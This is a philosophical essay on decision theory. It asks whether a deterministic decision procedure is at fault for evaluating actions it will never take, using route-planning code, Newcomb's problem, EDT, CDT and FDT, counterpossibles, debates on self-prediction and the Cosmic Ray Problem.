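# Is reasoning about impossible scenarios a defect in a decision procedure?

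## Comparing actions when only one can happen

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent estimates what would follow from each action and takes the one with the best prospects. But an agent whose behaviour follows fixed rules can take only one of those actions. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how such an agent should picture the actions it will not take, and about whether it matters that they could not have happened.

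For example, a driver has to cross a town by the north road or the south road, and a small route-planning program receives a map with the current traffic speeds.

```
1  read map
2  north_time = estimate("north", map)
3  south_time = estimate("south", map)
4  if north_time <= south_time: return "north"
5  return "south"
```

Suppose the driver runs the program on a Tuesday morning. Line 1 loads the length of each stretch of road and the speed of the traffic on it. For the north road, line 2 divides each length by the speed, adds up the results and stores 30 minutes. Line 3 does the same for the south road and stores 45. Line 4 compares the two numbers, and since 30 is smaller than 45, the program returns "north" and stops without running line 5.

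Line 3 estimates the time for the south road, even though the program cannot return "south" on Tuesday's map. Every run on that map gives 30 and 45 and the same answer. With a different input, such as a map on which a burst water main has pushed the north road up to 60 minutes, the test in line 4 would fail and line 5 would return "south". The program still needs the south road estimate on Tuesday's map, since it returns "north" only because 45 is the larger number. The estimate is also correct, because a driver who ignored the advice and went south would need about 45 minutes.

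Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, used a similar case in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He imagined a virtual world, run by a computer program that fixes every event in advance, in which an agent can move right and get some fruit or move left and fall off a cliff. The agent works out both results and moves right. Drescher argued that the agent never moves left precisely because it reasons about what would happen if it did. He concluded that choice is a kind of computation, like adding a list of numbers, and that it takes place even though its result is fixed in advance.

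### The terms

The route program is a decision procedure, meaning a rule or algorithm that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. It is also deterministic, meaning that its starting state and rules allow only one result. An option here is any action that the procedure evaluates as a candidate, whether or not it will take that action, so the program's options are "north" and "south". This definition is broad, and philosophers dispute what should count as an option. Mullen (2018), for instance, argues that a person's options are typically the decisions that the person is certain they can make. The broad definition suits a planning algorithm better because, as the essay *Possibility and Could-ness* points out, such an algorithm has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the start, or it has nothing to search through.

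A hypothetical is the imagined situation that a procedure uses to evaluate an option. In the route program, it is just the number 45 and the arithmetic behind it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper: an agent makes them from its beliefs, uses them and throws them away, but they are not beliefs themselves. An agent can therefore expect to go north and still note how long the south road would take, whereas believing both that it would go north and that it would go south would be a contradiction.

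A counterfactual is a statement of what would be the case if something false were true, such as "If the driver had taken the south road, the trip would have lasted 45 minutes." A hypothetical is a tool rather than a claim, but it usually involves counterfactuals, because the obvious way to build a hypothetical is to work out which counterfactuals are true.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which actions a deterministic procedure "could have taken", given that it will select exactly one, and what the world would look like if it took one of them. They set aside the first question and concentrate on the second, which requires imagining that a deterministic part of the environment does something it does not do. This is easy for the route program, because neither the map nor the traffic depends on which road the program returns. It becomes difficult when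 some part of the world depends on what the procedure will do.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what the agent will do. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only box B, and otherwise left it empty. She has now gone away, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

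| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The three theories that compete over this problem share a formula. Each scores an action *a* by its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable each one is in the hypothetical for *a*:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of outcome *o*, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of *o* in the hypothetical situation where the agent does *a*. The sum runs over all outcomes. The theories disagree only about how to construct that hypothetical situation, which the hooked arrow represents.

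According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action whose expected outcome is best given the news that the agent has taken it. News that the agent took one box would make it 99% likely that the predictor had filled box B, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the action whose expected causal effects are best. The agent builds each hypothetical by an intervention: in its model of the world, it sets the action to a chosen value, cuts the action off from its usual causes, and updates whatever the action affects. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, so the intervention doesn't change the box, and the probability *p* that it is full is the same in both hypotheticals. Taking only box B has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of *p* ×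 $1,000,000 plus $1,000. The second figure is larger whatever *p* is, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes, and usually finds box B empty because the predictor foresaw the choice.

Learning that an agent has acted is easy to confuse with intervening on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that a sensible person had picked up the $1, we would suspect a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But taking the $1 instead of the $100 would not make such a stranger appear, and would just leave the person $99 poorer.

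Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also uses interventions but makes them somewhere else. According to FDT, one should choose the output of one's decision function that would go with the best outcome, where the decision function is the mathematical function that turns the agent's beliefs and goals into an action. The predictor's forecast came from an accurate model of the agent, so the forecast and the action depend on the same function, much as two sound calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum. (Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.) When an FDT agent imagines its function returning "one box", the forecast changes along with the action, and box B is full with probability 0.99:

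0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

When it imagines the function returning "two boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent takes one box.

EDT leads to the same two sums in this problem. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's one-box value, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of EDT, an EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent. The lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's decision function, so imagining a different output of that function doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion.

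Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, concede that two-boxers tend to end up poor but consider this irrelevant, since a person who takes both boxes always gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes two-boxing rather than rationality, and that an agent can avoid the penalty by predictably taking one box. Whichever side is right, both compare a situation in which the agent takes one box with a situation in which it takes two, and if the agent is deterministic, one of those situations will never happen.

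### Ways for an imagined action to be impossible

"Never going to arise" covers several different things, and an objection to one of them may leave the others standing.

An imagined action can conflict with the past and the laws of nature taken together. If the laws are deterministic, the state of the world a century ago and the laws together determine which road the driver takes on Tuesday. Gallow observes in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that standard theories of counterfactuals then imply that if she had chosen differently, either something would have broken the laws or the universe would have started out differently.

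It can also contradict a mathematical fact about the procedure. The five lines of the route program define a function, and the value of that function on Tuesday's map is "north", just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT's calculation requires the agent to suppose that a certain function, given certain inputs, returns something other than its actual output. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible.

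Some hypotheticals require a perfect predictor to err. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a two-boxer who finds the million is unlikely but possible. When the predictor is infallible, a causal decision theorist still compares the two actions while holding the contents of box B fixed, so one of the two hypotheticals must contain a failed prediction.

Imagining an action can also mean imagining a situation that contradicts what the agent has observed. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the agent can see the million in box B. When an FDT agent considers what would happen if it took both boxes, it imagines that box B is probably empty, even though it can see that the box is full.

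One option can be impossible in more than one of these ways. If the computer and its surroundings are deterministic, then "south" on Tuesday's map conflicts with the past and the laws as well as with arithmetic, although no predictor is involved and no observation rules it out. Still, these kinds of impossibility do not reduce to one another. A cosmic ray might make the computer display "south", just as it might make a calculator show the wrong total, but no physical event could change the value of the function.

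An action can be possible for all the agent knows even when the past, the laws of nature and mathematics all rule it out. A driver who has worked out how long the northern road takes, but not the southern one, does not yet know which she will take, so either is open as far as she can tell. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a guide on an explanatory website, all but one of the worlds that a decision algorithm considers are logically impossible, but the agent usually cannot tell which ones while it is still deciding. Sandgren and Williamson similarly say that a person who believes in determinism will think that some of the outcomes under consideration would break a law of nature, without knowing which.

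This openness is relative to a particular agent and time. Jessica Taylor, in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, describes it as a limitation of the agent at the moment of decision, which a later version of the agent, or an outsider with more computing power, need not share. While the driver was still waiting for the answer, someone who had already run the route program on Tuesday's map would know that "south" was impossible.

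*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) contains an exchange about whether reasoning about impossible scenarios is a defect. An anonymous correspondent complained about a problem in which Death, a perfect predictor, is certain to find the agent. The usual CDT calculation gives some credence to an escape that the problem has ruled out, and the correspondent doubted that this was correct reasoning, even by CDT's own standards. Nate Soares, one of the originators of FDT, replied that reasoning about impossible scenarios is "not a strike against an algorithm", because any deterministic algorithm that works out what it should do has to imagine some of them. He criticized CDT instead for having agents imagine the wrong ones.

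That complaint presupposes an answer to whether impossible hypotheticals are a fault in a procedure, and the answer is not equally obvious for every kind of impossibility.

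## Must a decision procedure represent actions it will not take?

Written out in full, Soares's defence of impossible hypotheticals has five steps.

1. A deterministic decision procedure returns exactly one action for each input.
2. To choose by consequences, it has to assign consequences to at least two options.
3. At least one of those options is not the action it returns.
4. So it represents the consequences of something that cannot happen.
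5. What every such procedure does is no defect in any one of them.

A critic could accept steps 1 to 4, which describe how procedures work, without accepting step 5, which is a judgement about their merits.

Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) comes close to stating the first four steps. Let *f* be an optimal decision function and *x* the problem it faces, and suppose *b* is the only best action, so *f*(*x*) = *b*. To establish that *b* is best, the function has to calculate the expected utility of some other action *c*. The agent therefore has to ask what would happen if *f*(*x*) = *c*, even though *f*(*x*) = *c* is impossible. Topper infers that an optimal procedure must be handling such questions somehow.

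The idea is older than this formulation. Drescher, whose imaginary agent stays off the cliff because it works out what would happen there, also gave a practical reason for building agents that way. An agent that correctly anticipates the results of its candidate actions will reach its goals more often than one that acts at random or one that does nothing on the grounds that the future is already settled. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of the work on FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) pointed out that such an agent therefore pictures a logically inconsistent world for every decision it imagines except one.

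### One output for each input

Step 1 follows from the definition of "deterministic", as long as the input includes everything that affects the result. If the route program also read the clock and preferred the south road after dark, the time of day would be part of its input. Randomness is a more serious challenge, because a procedure that picks at random seems to have several possible outputs. Picking at random is useful in many games, since an opponent who notices that a player always throws rock will throw paper.

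Computers usually randomise with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, called the seed, into numbers that look random. A toy version multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Suppose a route program returns "north" when the result is even and "south" when it is odd. A seed of 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the program returns "north". A seed of 4 gives 23, which leaves 7, so it returns "south". The seed is part of the program's starting state, and a program that starts with 7 returns "north" every time. The generator only makes the answer harder to guess, and with that seed "south" is as impossible as it was without the generator.

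Using the generator doesn't get rid of untaken options either. If a program uses it without estimating the travel time on either road, the program isn't choosing by consequences. If the program estimates both times and then uses the generator to settle a near tie, it has already worked out a travel time for a road it will not recommend.

A procedure that used a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, might be different, because it really could take either road. Topper deals with this case by treating a randomised plan as an action in its own right. The procedure chooses "toss a coin" by a deterministic calculation, so it will choose the same plan whenever it faces the same problem. The impossible options are now the plans it rejected, such as going north without tossing a coin. A chooser also may not want randomness, since, as *Possibility and Could-ness* points out, an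 agent that decided at random would hardly be in control of its decision.

### What a search can reach

The case for step 2 comes largely from planning programs. A simple planner receives a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. In forward chaining, it keeps a growing collection of states found to be reachable from the start, and it has a plan once the collection includes the goal. If a car can be driven from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, the planner can mark Berkeley as reachable while the car is still in San Jose.

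In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky proposes that when people talk about their choices, saying an agent "could" bring about a state means that it has found a chain of actions that would lead there. In this sense, a person standing on a cliff could jump, because jumping is one of the actions from which her search begins. It may still be physically impossible for her to jump, because her brain is built so that it would never select that action. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky insisted that choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently.

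A search needn't consider its options one at a time. The essay gives the example of covering a damaged board with dominoes. If the squares alternate between grey and yellow, every domino covers one of each, so a board with unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares can't be covered. Someone who notices this can rule out every arrangement on that board at once. But she rules them out because they would fail to cover the board, which is a claim about the consequences of moves she will never make.

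In *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* (2009), Anna Salamon tried to explain why anyone would build a "could/should agent", a machine that has a list of actions it "could" take, estimates what "would" follow from each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. She imagined a designer who sends a machine called Joe into the world to earn as much as possible for the designer. Suppose that Joe's wiring affects earnings only through what Joe does, or would do, in each situation. Then a designer with unlimited computing power could work out the best response to every situation beforehand and wire those responses in, and Joe would earn just as much without evaluating anything.

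On Salamon's account, the could/should design has an advantage only when computation is limited. A chess program that evaluates moves during the game can devote its computation to the position it faces instead of preparing an answer to every position that might have come up. She also noted that the design might be a poor one if the heat from a machine's computing had effects as large as those of its actions. The designer might then prefer a machine that did something other than deliberate.

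### Procedures that do not compare

Salamon's wired-in Joe is a counterexample to a strong reading of step 2. A route program could also consist of a table that lists every possible traffic map with the correct road beside it. Given Tuesday's map, it would find the matching row and return "north" without estimating either journey. This would be a deterministic decision procedure, although the table would be absurdly large. A town with 20 stretches of road and ten possible speeds on each would need 10²⁰ rows.

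In the comments on Salamon's outline, Vladimir Nesov doubted that the contrast between agents and tables was important, since an agent is in effect a highly compressed table. Silas Barta asked why a planet wouldn't also count as a could/should agent, given that it "could" have moved elsewhere if the masses of other bodies had been different. One reply was that agents differ from planets in their internal workings, since nothing in a planet's motion amounts to evaluating several choices and predicting their results.

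That reply seems right for the purposes of step 2. The table and the original route program give the same answer on every map, but only the route program calculates that the south road takes 45 minutes. Whether a procedure represents untaken actions therefore depends on how it reaches its answers, and cannot be determined from the answers alone. The distinction is easy to draw for a program with readable code but harder for a brain, and no one in the discussion under Salamon's outline gave a precise test.

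A defender of step 2 might reply that somebody compared the roads when filling in the table. That is true if a planner wrote the table, but a procedure can also arise without anyone imagining anything, as the reflex to pull a hand away from a hot pan did. Natural selection favoured this reflex because some animals actually pulled away and others were burned, and the reflex does not need to represent a burn in order to work.

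Some learned policies also work this way. A system might try both roads on thousands of days, adjusting itself after each trip so that a quick road becomes a more likely choice on similar maps. The trained system goes straight from map to road, with no model of outcomes. Slow journeys on the south road shaped its choices, but those journeys actually took place, and it doesn't predict another one on Tuesday. If the system instead stores an expected time for each road and picks the lower, step 2 is true of it, because it assigns a consequence to going south even if it has no information about why that road is slow.

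The most awkward case for step 2 is a procedure that does look at consequences and simply stops early:

```
1  read map
2  for road in ["north", "south"]:
3      if estimate(road, map) < 40: return road
4  return "north"
```

On Tuesday's map, line 3 estimates the north road at 30 minutes, which is under 40, so it returns "north". The program never estimates the south road, so the only action it evaluates is the one it takes. It still chooses by consequences in an ordinary sense, since it would not have accepted the north road so readily at 60 minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point in the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*: the algorithms in our heads might never enumerate many of the possibilities we regard as open to us.

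Tuesday's calculation doesn't include the south road, even if the number 40 reflects an assumption about the alternatives. A limit of 40 minutes makes sense only if a faster road is rarely worth looking for, which might explain why the programmer chose it. A better response is that on some other days the program does work out the length of a journey it will not recommend. When a burst main slows the north road to 60 minutes and the south road takes 35, line 3 estimates the north road first, rejects it, and then returns "south".

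Step 2 should therefore require that the procedure evaluate an option and then reject it, which is all that step 3 needs. Comparing two options guarantees this if they exclude each other. "Take the north road" and "take the north road with the radio on" do not, because they could describe a single trip. A tie makes no difference. If both roads took 30 minutes, the original route program would return "north" and the south road would still go unused. Evaluating one option is enough if the procedure rejects it and falls back on a default.

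The argument then applies to any deterministic procedure whenever it evaluates an option it does not return. This excludes lookup tables, reflexes and policies that make no estimates, and it includes the program with the 40-minute limit only on some days. The argument applies to EDT, CDT and FDT, as usually stated, whenever there is a choice to make, because their shared formula scores every available action.

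### Models with and without the agent

Step 4 is harder to assess, because "represents the consequences of something that cannot happen" might describe a sensible estimate or a contradiction, depending on what the procedure's model of the world contains.

The route program's model, *M*, contains Tuesday's map and the rule for turning lengths and speeds into travel times. Nothing in *M* determines which road the program will return, so supposing that the car takes the south road doesn't contradict *M*. Together, *M* and this supposition imply a journey of 45 minutes. Supposing that the car takes the north road is equally consistent with *M*. The south road is impossible because of a fact about the program, and *M* contains no such facts.

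One commenter on Salamon's outline noted that a computer stores the statement "Obama is president" in the same form as "McCain is president" and reasons about both by the same rules. Which statement is true depends only on the world outside the computer.

*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002) bases an account of free will on this separation. In this account, the mechanism that makes a choice is deterministic, but it generates the alternatives by using a non-deterministic theory "as a computational device". Such a theory allows one situation to have several possible continuations. A deterministic machine can use it without inconsistency, just as a printed map can show roads that its owner will never drive on. For procedures of this sort, step 4 is true but harmless, because the procedures describe a situation that will not arise and the description is coherent.

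Now suppose that the model also contains the five lines of the original route program, together with the information that Tuesday's map is their input. This larger model implies that the program returns "north", because 30 is smaller than 45. Adding the supposition that it returns "south" produces a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the enlarged model would imply that the southern journey takes 45 minutes and also that it takes three. (In a similar way, as *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains, an agent that is already sure of its action can derive that any other would be a disaster.)

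Deriving the contradiction from the program also requires its input. A city planner who has the program's five lines but no traffic figures for Tuesday can consistently suppose that it returns "south" because, for all she knows, the north road is blocked. A model can also include the agent without including any code. If the database of roads also contained the sentence "this driver always goes north", supposing that the driver goes south would contradict it. A model leaves the agent out, in the relevant sense, only if nothing in it determines the agent's choice.

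Interventions let a model include the agent without the contradiction. In *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, a later post in the same series, Salamon illustrated this with a small causal diagram of a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To find out how many would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny, one keeps the day as Wednesday, sets the weather to "sunny", ignores the season, and recalculates the crowd. To make a decision, the agent does the same with a variable that represents its choice. Each "could" is a possible value of this variable, and each "would" is the result of setting the variable to that value. The calculation leaves out the fact that would have contradicted the supposition, just as it left out the season.

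Salamon noted that when an agent considers a hypothetical choice, it can imagine changing at least three things. CDT changes the agent's action, and FDT changes the output of the agent's algorithm. A third option is to change the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. This would also change the forecast of a predictor who scanned that circuitry. It would not affect a distant machine that runs the same algorithm but has never scanned the agent, whereas changing the algorithm's output would.

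A cut removes the contradiction only if nothing else in the model determines the agent's output. In a counterexample from Yudkowsky, an agent called Andy faces Newcomb's problem after the predictor has run a simulation of him that carries out the same computation he does. If Andy supposes that he takes one box while the simulation still takes two, he is supposing that one computation has two different outputs. Cutting the links into Andy's own action doesn't help, because the simulation is still in the model. Changing the output of the shared computation makes both choose the same action, but then Andy has to suppose that a fixed computation returns something other than what it returns.

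The two kinds of model also suggest different ways to test a hypothetical. Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist proposing that an outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the button for one box on the agent's behalf. Box B would be empty, as the causal theorist expected. Yudkowsky's own side proposes that the agent choose one box itself and look inside, where it should find the million. For the south road, the corresponding tests give the same result. The journey takes about 45 minutes whether a stranger seizes the wheel or the program itself somehow recommends going south, so the route program loses nothing by leaving itself out of its model. In Newcomb's problem the tests give different results because part of the world depends on how the agent decides.

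Yudkowsky has a more general objection to leaving the agent out. An intervention requires someone outside a causal diagram to change something inside it. A diagram of the whole universe, including every possible experimenter, would yield only one prediction, since nobody would be left outside to intervene. Agents are part of physics, he argues, so a decision theory should not need a special boundary around them. This is a good reason to think that a complete model would contain the agent, but some decisions, such as choosing between two roads, plainly don't need a complete model.

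Another approach includes the agent but changes enough of the world around it to make each option consistent. *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism* recommends constructing a whole universe for each option, with a brain state and a past that fit the choice, and then ranking these universes as an outsider would. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes a choice between a universe where the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 and one where it takes both and gets $1,000. Neither universe contains a contradiction, but they have different pasts. The essay concedes that it is unclear whether comparing them is fair, because the agent seems to face a different set of boxes in each.

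Yudkowsky's own theory keeps the agent's computation in the model and relies on the agent not yet knowing which of the outputs it imagines are impossible. He claims this as an advantage over CDT, arguing that CDT agents imagine worlds they could know to be impossible.

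## Is it enough not to know what one will do?

A driver still waiting for the route program's answer can regard either road as open, and perhaps choosing requires no more than that. On this view, an agent needn't consider scenarios in which the laws of nature are broken or mathematics is false, as long as it doesn't know what it will choose. The worry is that some agents can predict their own choices.

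### Deliberating without knowing

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that anyone who deliberates between two actions shows that she believes both are possible for her. A determinist believes that at most one is possible, so on this view a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs. Van Inwagen imagined a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. The man can wonder which door will open, but it is hard to see how he could deliberate about which one to leave by.

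Compatibilists, who think that free choice can coexist with determinism, usually reply that the possibility involved is epistemic, meaning that an action is open if nothing the agent regards as settled excludes it. Tomis Kapitan defended such a view in 1986. An agent can consistently believe that the past fixes their choice while not knowing what that choice will be.

The example of the two doors shows that ignorance alone isn't enough, because the man also doesn't know which door he will leave by. Derk Pereboom therefore added a second condition in 2008. For each action, the agent must believe that if deliberation led her to judge it best, she would normally do it. The man doesn't believe this, since he thinks one door would stay shut whatever he judged. Dana Nelkin proposed the related condition that a deliberator must regard her deliberation as explaining what she does.

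Pereboom's condition makes it harder to avoid counterfactuals altogether. It requires the driver to believe that she would go south if she judged the south road best. On Tuesday she will not judge it best, so her belief is about something that won't happen, though she doesn't know that yet.

### Counterfactual nonrealism

Jessica Taylor described a more austere position called "counterfactual nonrealism". According to this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the agent's actions, its observations and, before it acts, its uncertainty about what it will do.

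The agent uses material conditionals instead of counterfactuals. The material conditional "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Before acting, the route program could establish from Tuesday's map that the journey takes 30 minutes if it returns "north" and 45 if it returns "south". It could then choose the action with the better guaranteed result.

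Once the program has returned "north", anyone who knows this can prove every material conditional that begins "if it returned 'south'", including one on which the journey takes five minutes. Taylor accepted that these conditionals are useful only for a short time, but this makes it difficult for one agent to assess another's choice. A mechanic who has already run the program can't use them to show that it picked the faster road, although the ordinary claim that the south road would have taken 45 minutes still holds. Partly for this reason, Taylor later favoured a different account.

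Material conditionals cause trouble even before the agent is certain. Suppose the driver is 90% sure that she will go north. The conditional "if I go south, I will arrive in five minutes" is false only if she goes south and takes longer, which is at most 10% likely. So she should be at least 90% confident in the conditional, though it would be terrible advice. A conditional probability avoids this because it counts only the cases in which she goes south, and she arrives in five minutes in almost none of those.

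### Actions with probability zero

EDT relies on conditional probabilities, and the standard definition is a ratio:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

Suppose an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem is 60% sure that she will take one box, and gives a probability of 0.594 to taking one box and finding it full. Her credence (degree of belief) that the box is full, given that she takes only that box, is 0.594 / 0.6 = 0.99. If she is only 10% sure that she will take one box, the calculation is 0.099 / 0.1, which is also 0.99. She can therefore evaluate an action properly while thinking it unlikely. But if she is certain that she will take both boxes, the calculation becomes 0 / 0, which is undefined. For this reason, Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, defines credence in one thing given another only where the agent's credence in the condition is above zero.

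The version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss does not evaluate actions the agent is certain she won't take. An agent who is certain that she will take $1 rather than $100 cannot evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Her belief turns out to be accurate, so no experience will correct it. As Wolfgang Spohn observed in 1977, the right extreme belief about her own choice could make an EDT agent do anything, whatever else she knew.

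One repair is to stop treating the ratio as a definition. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, suggests that an agent could have a probability for a consequence given an action without having a probability for the action. He would even allow a probability given an action whose own probability is zero. He requires only that the agent's probabilities could form part of a complete set that obeys the ratio wherever the condition has a positive probability. An agent who is certain to take $1 could then still hold that she will be $100 richer given that she takes the $100.

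This requirement is too easy to meet. It also permits her to believe that, given that she takes the $100, the building will collapse, because the ratio is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Something else has to favour the sensible answer, and counterfactuals were meant to do that.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Perhaps the problem never arises, because an agent has no credences about its choice while it is still choosing. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) states the issue as whether someone can treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to doing it. Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of zero or one from the strong thesis that it gives them no probabilities at all.

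*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends the strong thesis and corrects the weak one. Levi points out that an event with probability zero can still be possible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads would settle at one half with probability one, but nobody could rule out a sequence in which it didn't. In Levi's version of the weak thesis, an option must remain a serious possibility for the agent but can have probability zero.

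The arguments for the strong thesis concern bets. If someone thinks $90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $200 when it rains, her credence in rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Spohn argued that this measure fails for a person's own actions. Suppose going north is worth $4 more to the driver than going south, and someone offers her a bet that she will go south. If the bet costs $10 and pays $15, she gains $5 by winning, so it is worth buying the bet and going south. If it costs $4 and pays $6, she gains only $2, so it isn't worth it. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, but she accepts the first bet and refuses the second. She therefore has no fixed betting rate for going south, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will go south.

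Rabinowicz replies that the driver would buy the $10 bet only if she were sure that she would then go south, which requires her to be sure of her own rationality. But a deliberator who is sure that she will act rationally and can work out what is rational already knows what she will do. Spohn's argument would then require the kind of certainty that even the weak thesis rules out.

Levi uses bets differently. Suppose an agent prefers action *a* to action *b* and may also bet on *a*. Since she controls both the bet and the action, she can buy the bet, do *a* and win. She should be willing to pay up to $10 for a $10 prize, which is a betting rate of one. If that rate is her credence, she is certain that she will do *a*, and by the weak thesis *b* is no longer an option for her. The same reasoning removes every other inferior option, so a principle of rational choice would have nothing to rule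 out. Levi avoids this result by denying that deliberating agents should have credences about their options. He says such credences would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", but not that they would be incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects that a person may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Similarly, someone who doubts that she will do *a* may refuse to pay $10 for a $10 prize. Levi answers that someone with this doubt is not treating *a* as under her control, so she is predicting rather than deliberating.

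Both arguments seem to show that bets are a poor measure of belief about things one controls. A person who bets that she will raise her hand, and then raises it, has revealed a plan to collect the prize. We would need a further argument to show that she had no belief about whether she would raise it, and Levi makes his conclusion conditional on equating credences with betting rates.

The strong thesis also has a high price. Suppose that 99% of one-boxers find box B full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty, and that 99% of full boxes go to one-boxers and 99% of empty ones to two-boxers. Let *x* be the agent's credence that she will take one box, and *y* her credence that the box is full. By a method that Rabinowicz gives, these figures yield two equations:

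x = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y)

y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)

The only solution is *x* = *y* = 0.5. An agent who accepts all four percentages therefore has a credence about her own choice, even if she didn't mean to form one. Levi concludes that if stating predicaments like Newcomb's requires probabilities for the agent's options, they are not proper decision problems. This conclusion would remove the main case over which CDT and EDT disagree.

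In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the thesis. He argues that if it were true, gaps would appear in people's credences whenever they deliberated rationally, and these gaps would cause problems for the ratio formula and for the usual account of how to learn from evidence. According to Vavova, he considers the thesis implausible and theoretically bankrupt. James Joyce has defended credences about one's own acts on the ground that they are self-fulfilling. A deliberator who regards herself as free can become confident that she will do something by deciding to do it, whatever the earlier evidence suggested.

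If Hájek and Joyce are right, an agent can have credences about its choice, and the arithmetic allows one of them to be zero. An agent that knows its own program might calculate the output, while one that is unsure which algorithm it runs could be more uncertain about what it will do.

### The Cosmic Ray Problem

A defender of EDT can reply that the problem arises only if an agent is certain to take the $1, and that no one ever is, because a cosmic ray could strike her brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the Cosmic Ray Problem to test this reply. An agent must take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

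Suppose an EDT agent called Eve expects to take the $1 unless a ray hits her. Taking the $100 now has a positive probability, so the formula gives an answer, but that probability comes entirely from rays. Given that she takes the $100, a ray must have hit her, so she ends up with $100 − $1,000 = −$900. $1 is better, so she takes the $1. Her expectation was therefore correct, since she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her.

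A CDT or FDT agent doesn't get stuck in this way. She considers a ray equally unlikely whichever option she imagines choosing, so she takes the $100. If someone had warned her that she only takes it when hit by a ray, her choice would prove the warning false.

More doubt would solve Eve's problem, but it has to be doubt about her own reasoning. Suppose rays strike one time in a million, and let *q* be her credence that her reasoning will favour the $100.

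| *q* | Probability of a ray, given that she takes $100 | Expected value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | about 1/2 | about −$400 |
| 10 in a million | about 1/11 | about $9 |
| 1 in a thousand | about 1/1,000 | about $99 |

Taking the $1 is worth about $1 in every row, so Eve switches to the $100 once *q* exceeds about nine in a million. If she had started out nearly sure of taking the $100, taking the $1 would have been a sign of a ray and worth about −$999, so she would have taken the $100. Both expectations are self-confirming, but expecting to take the $100 leaves her $99 better off.

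An evidentialist (a defender of EDT) can fairly object that a sensible agent wouldn't start out so sure she would take the $1. But the EDT formula doesn't explain where her starting beliefs come from, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. When discussing another problem, they adopt Joyce's complaint that EDT can hardly be the correct theory of choice if an EDT agent does well only when someone else identifies the best action and trains her to expect it.

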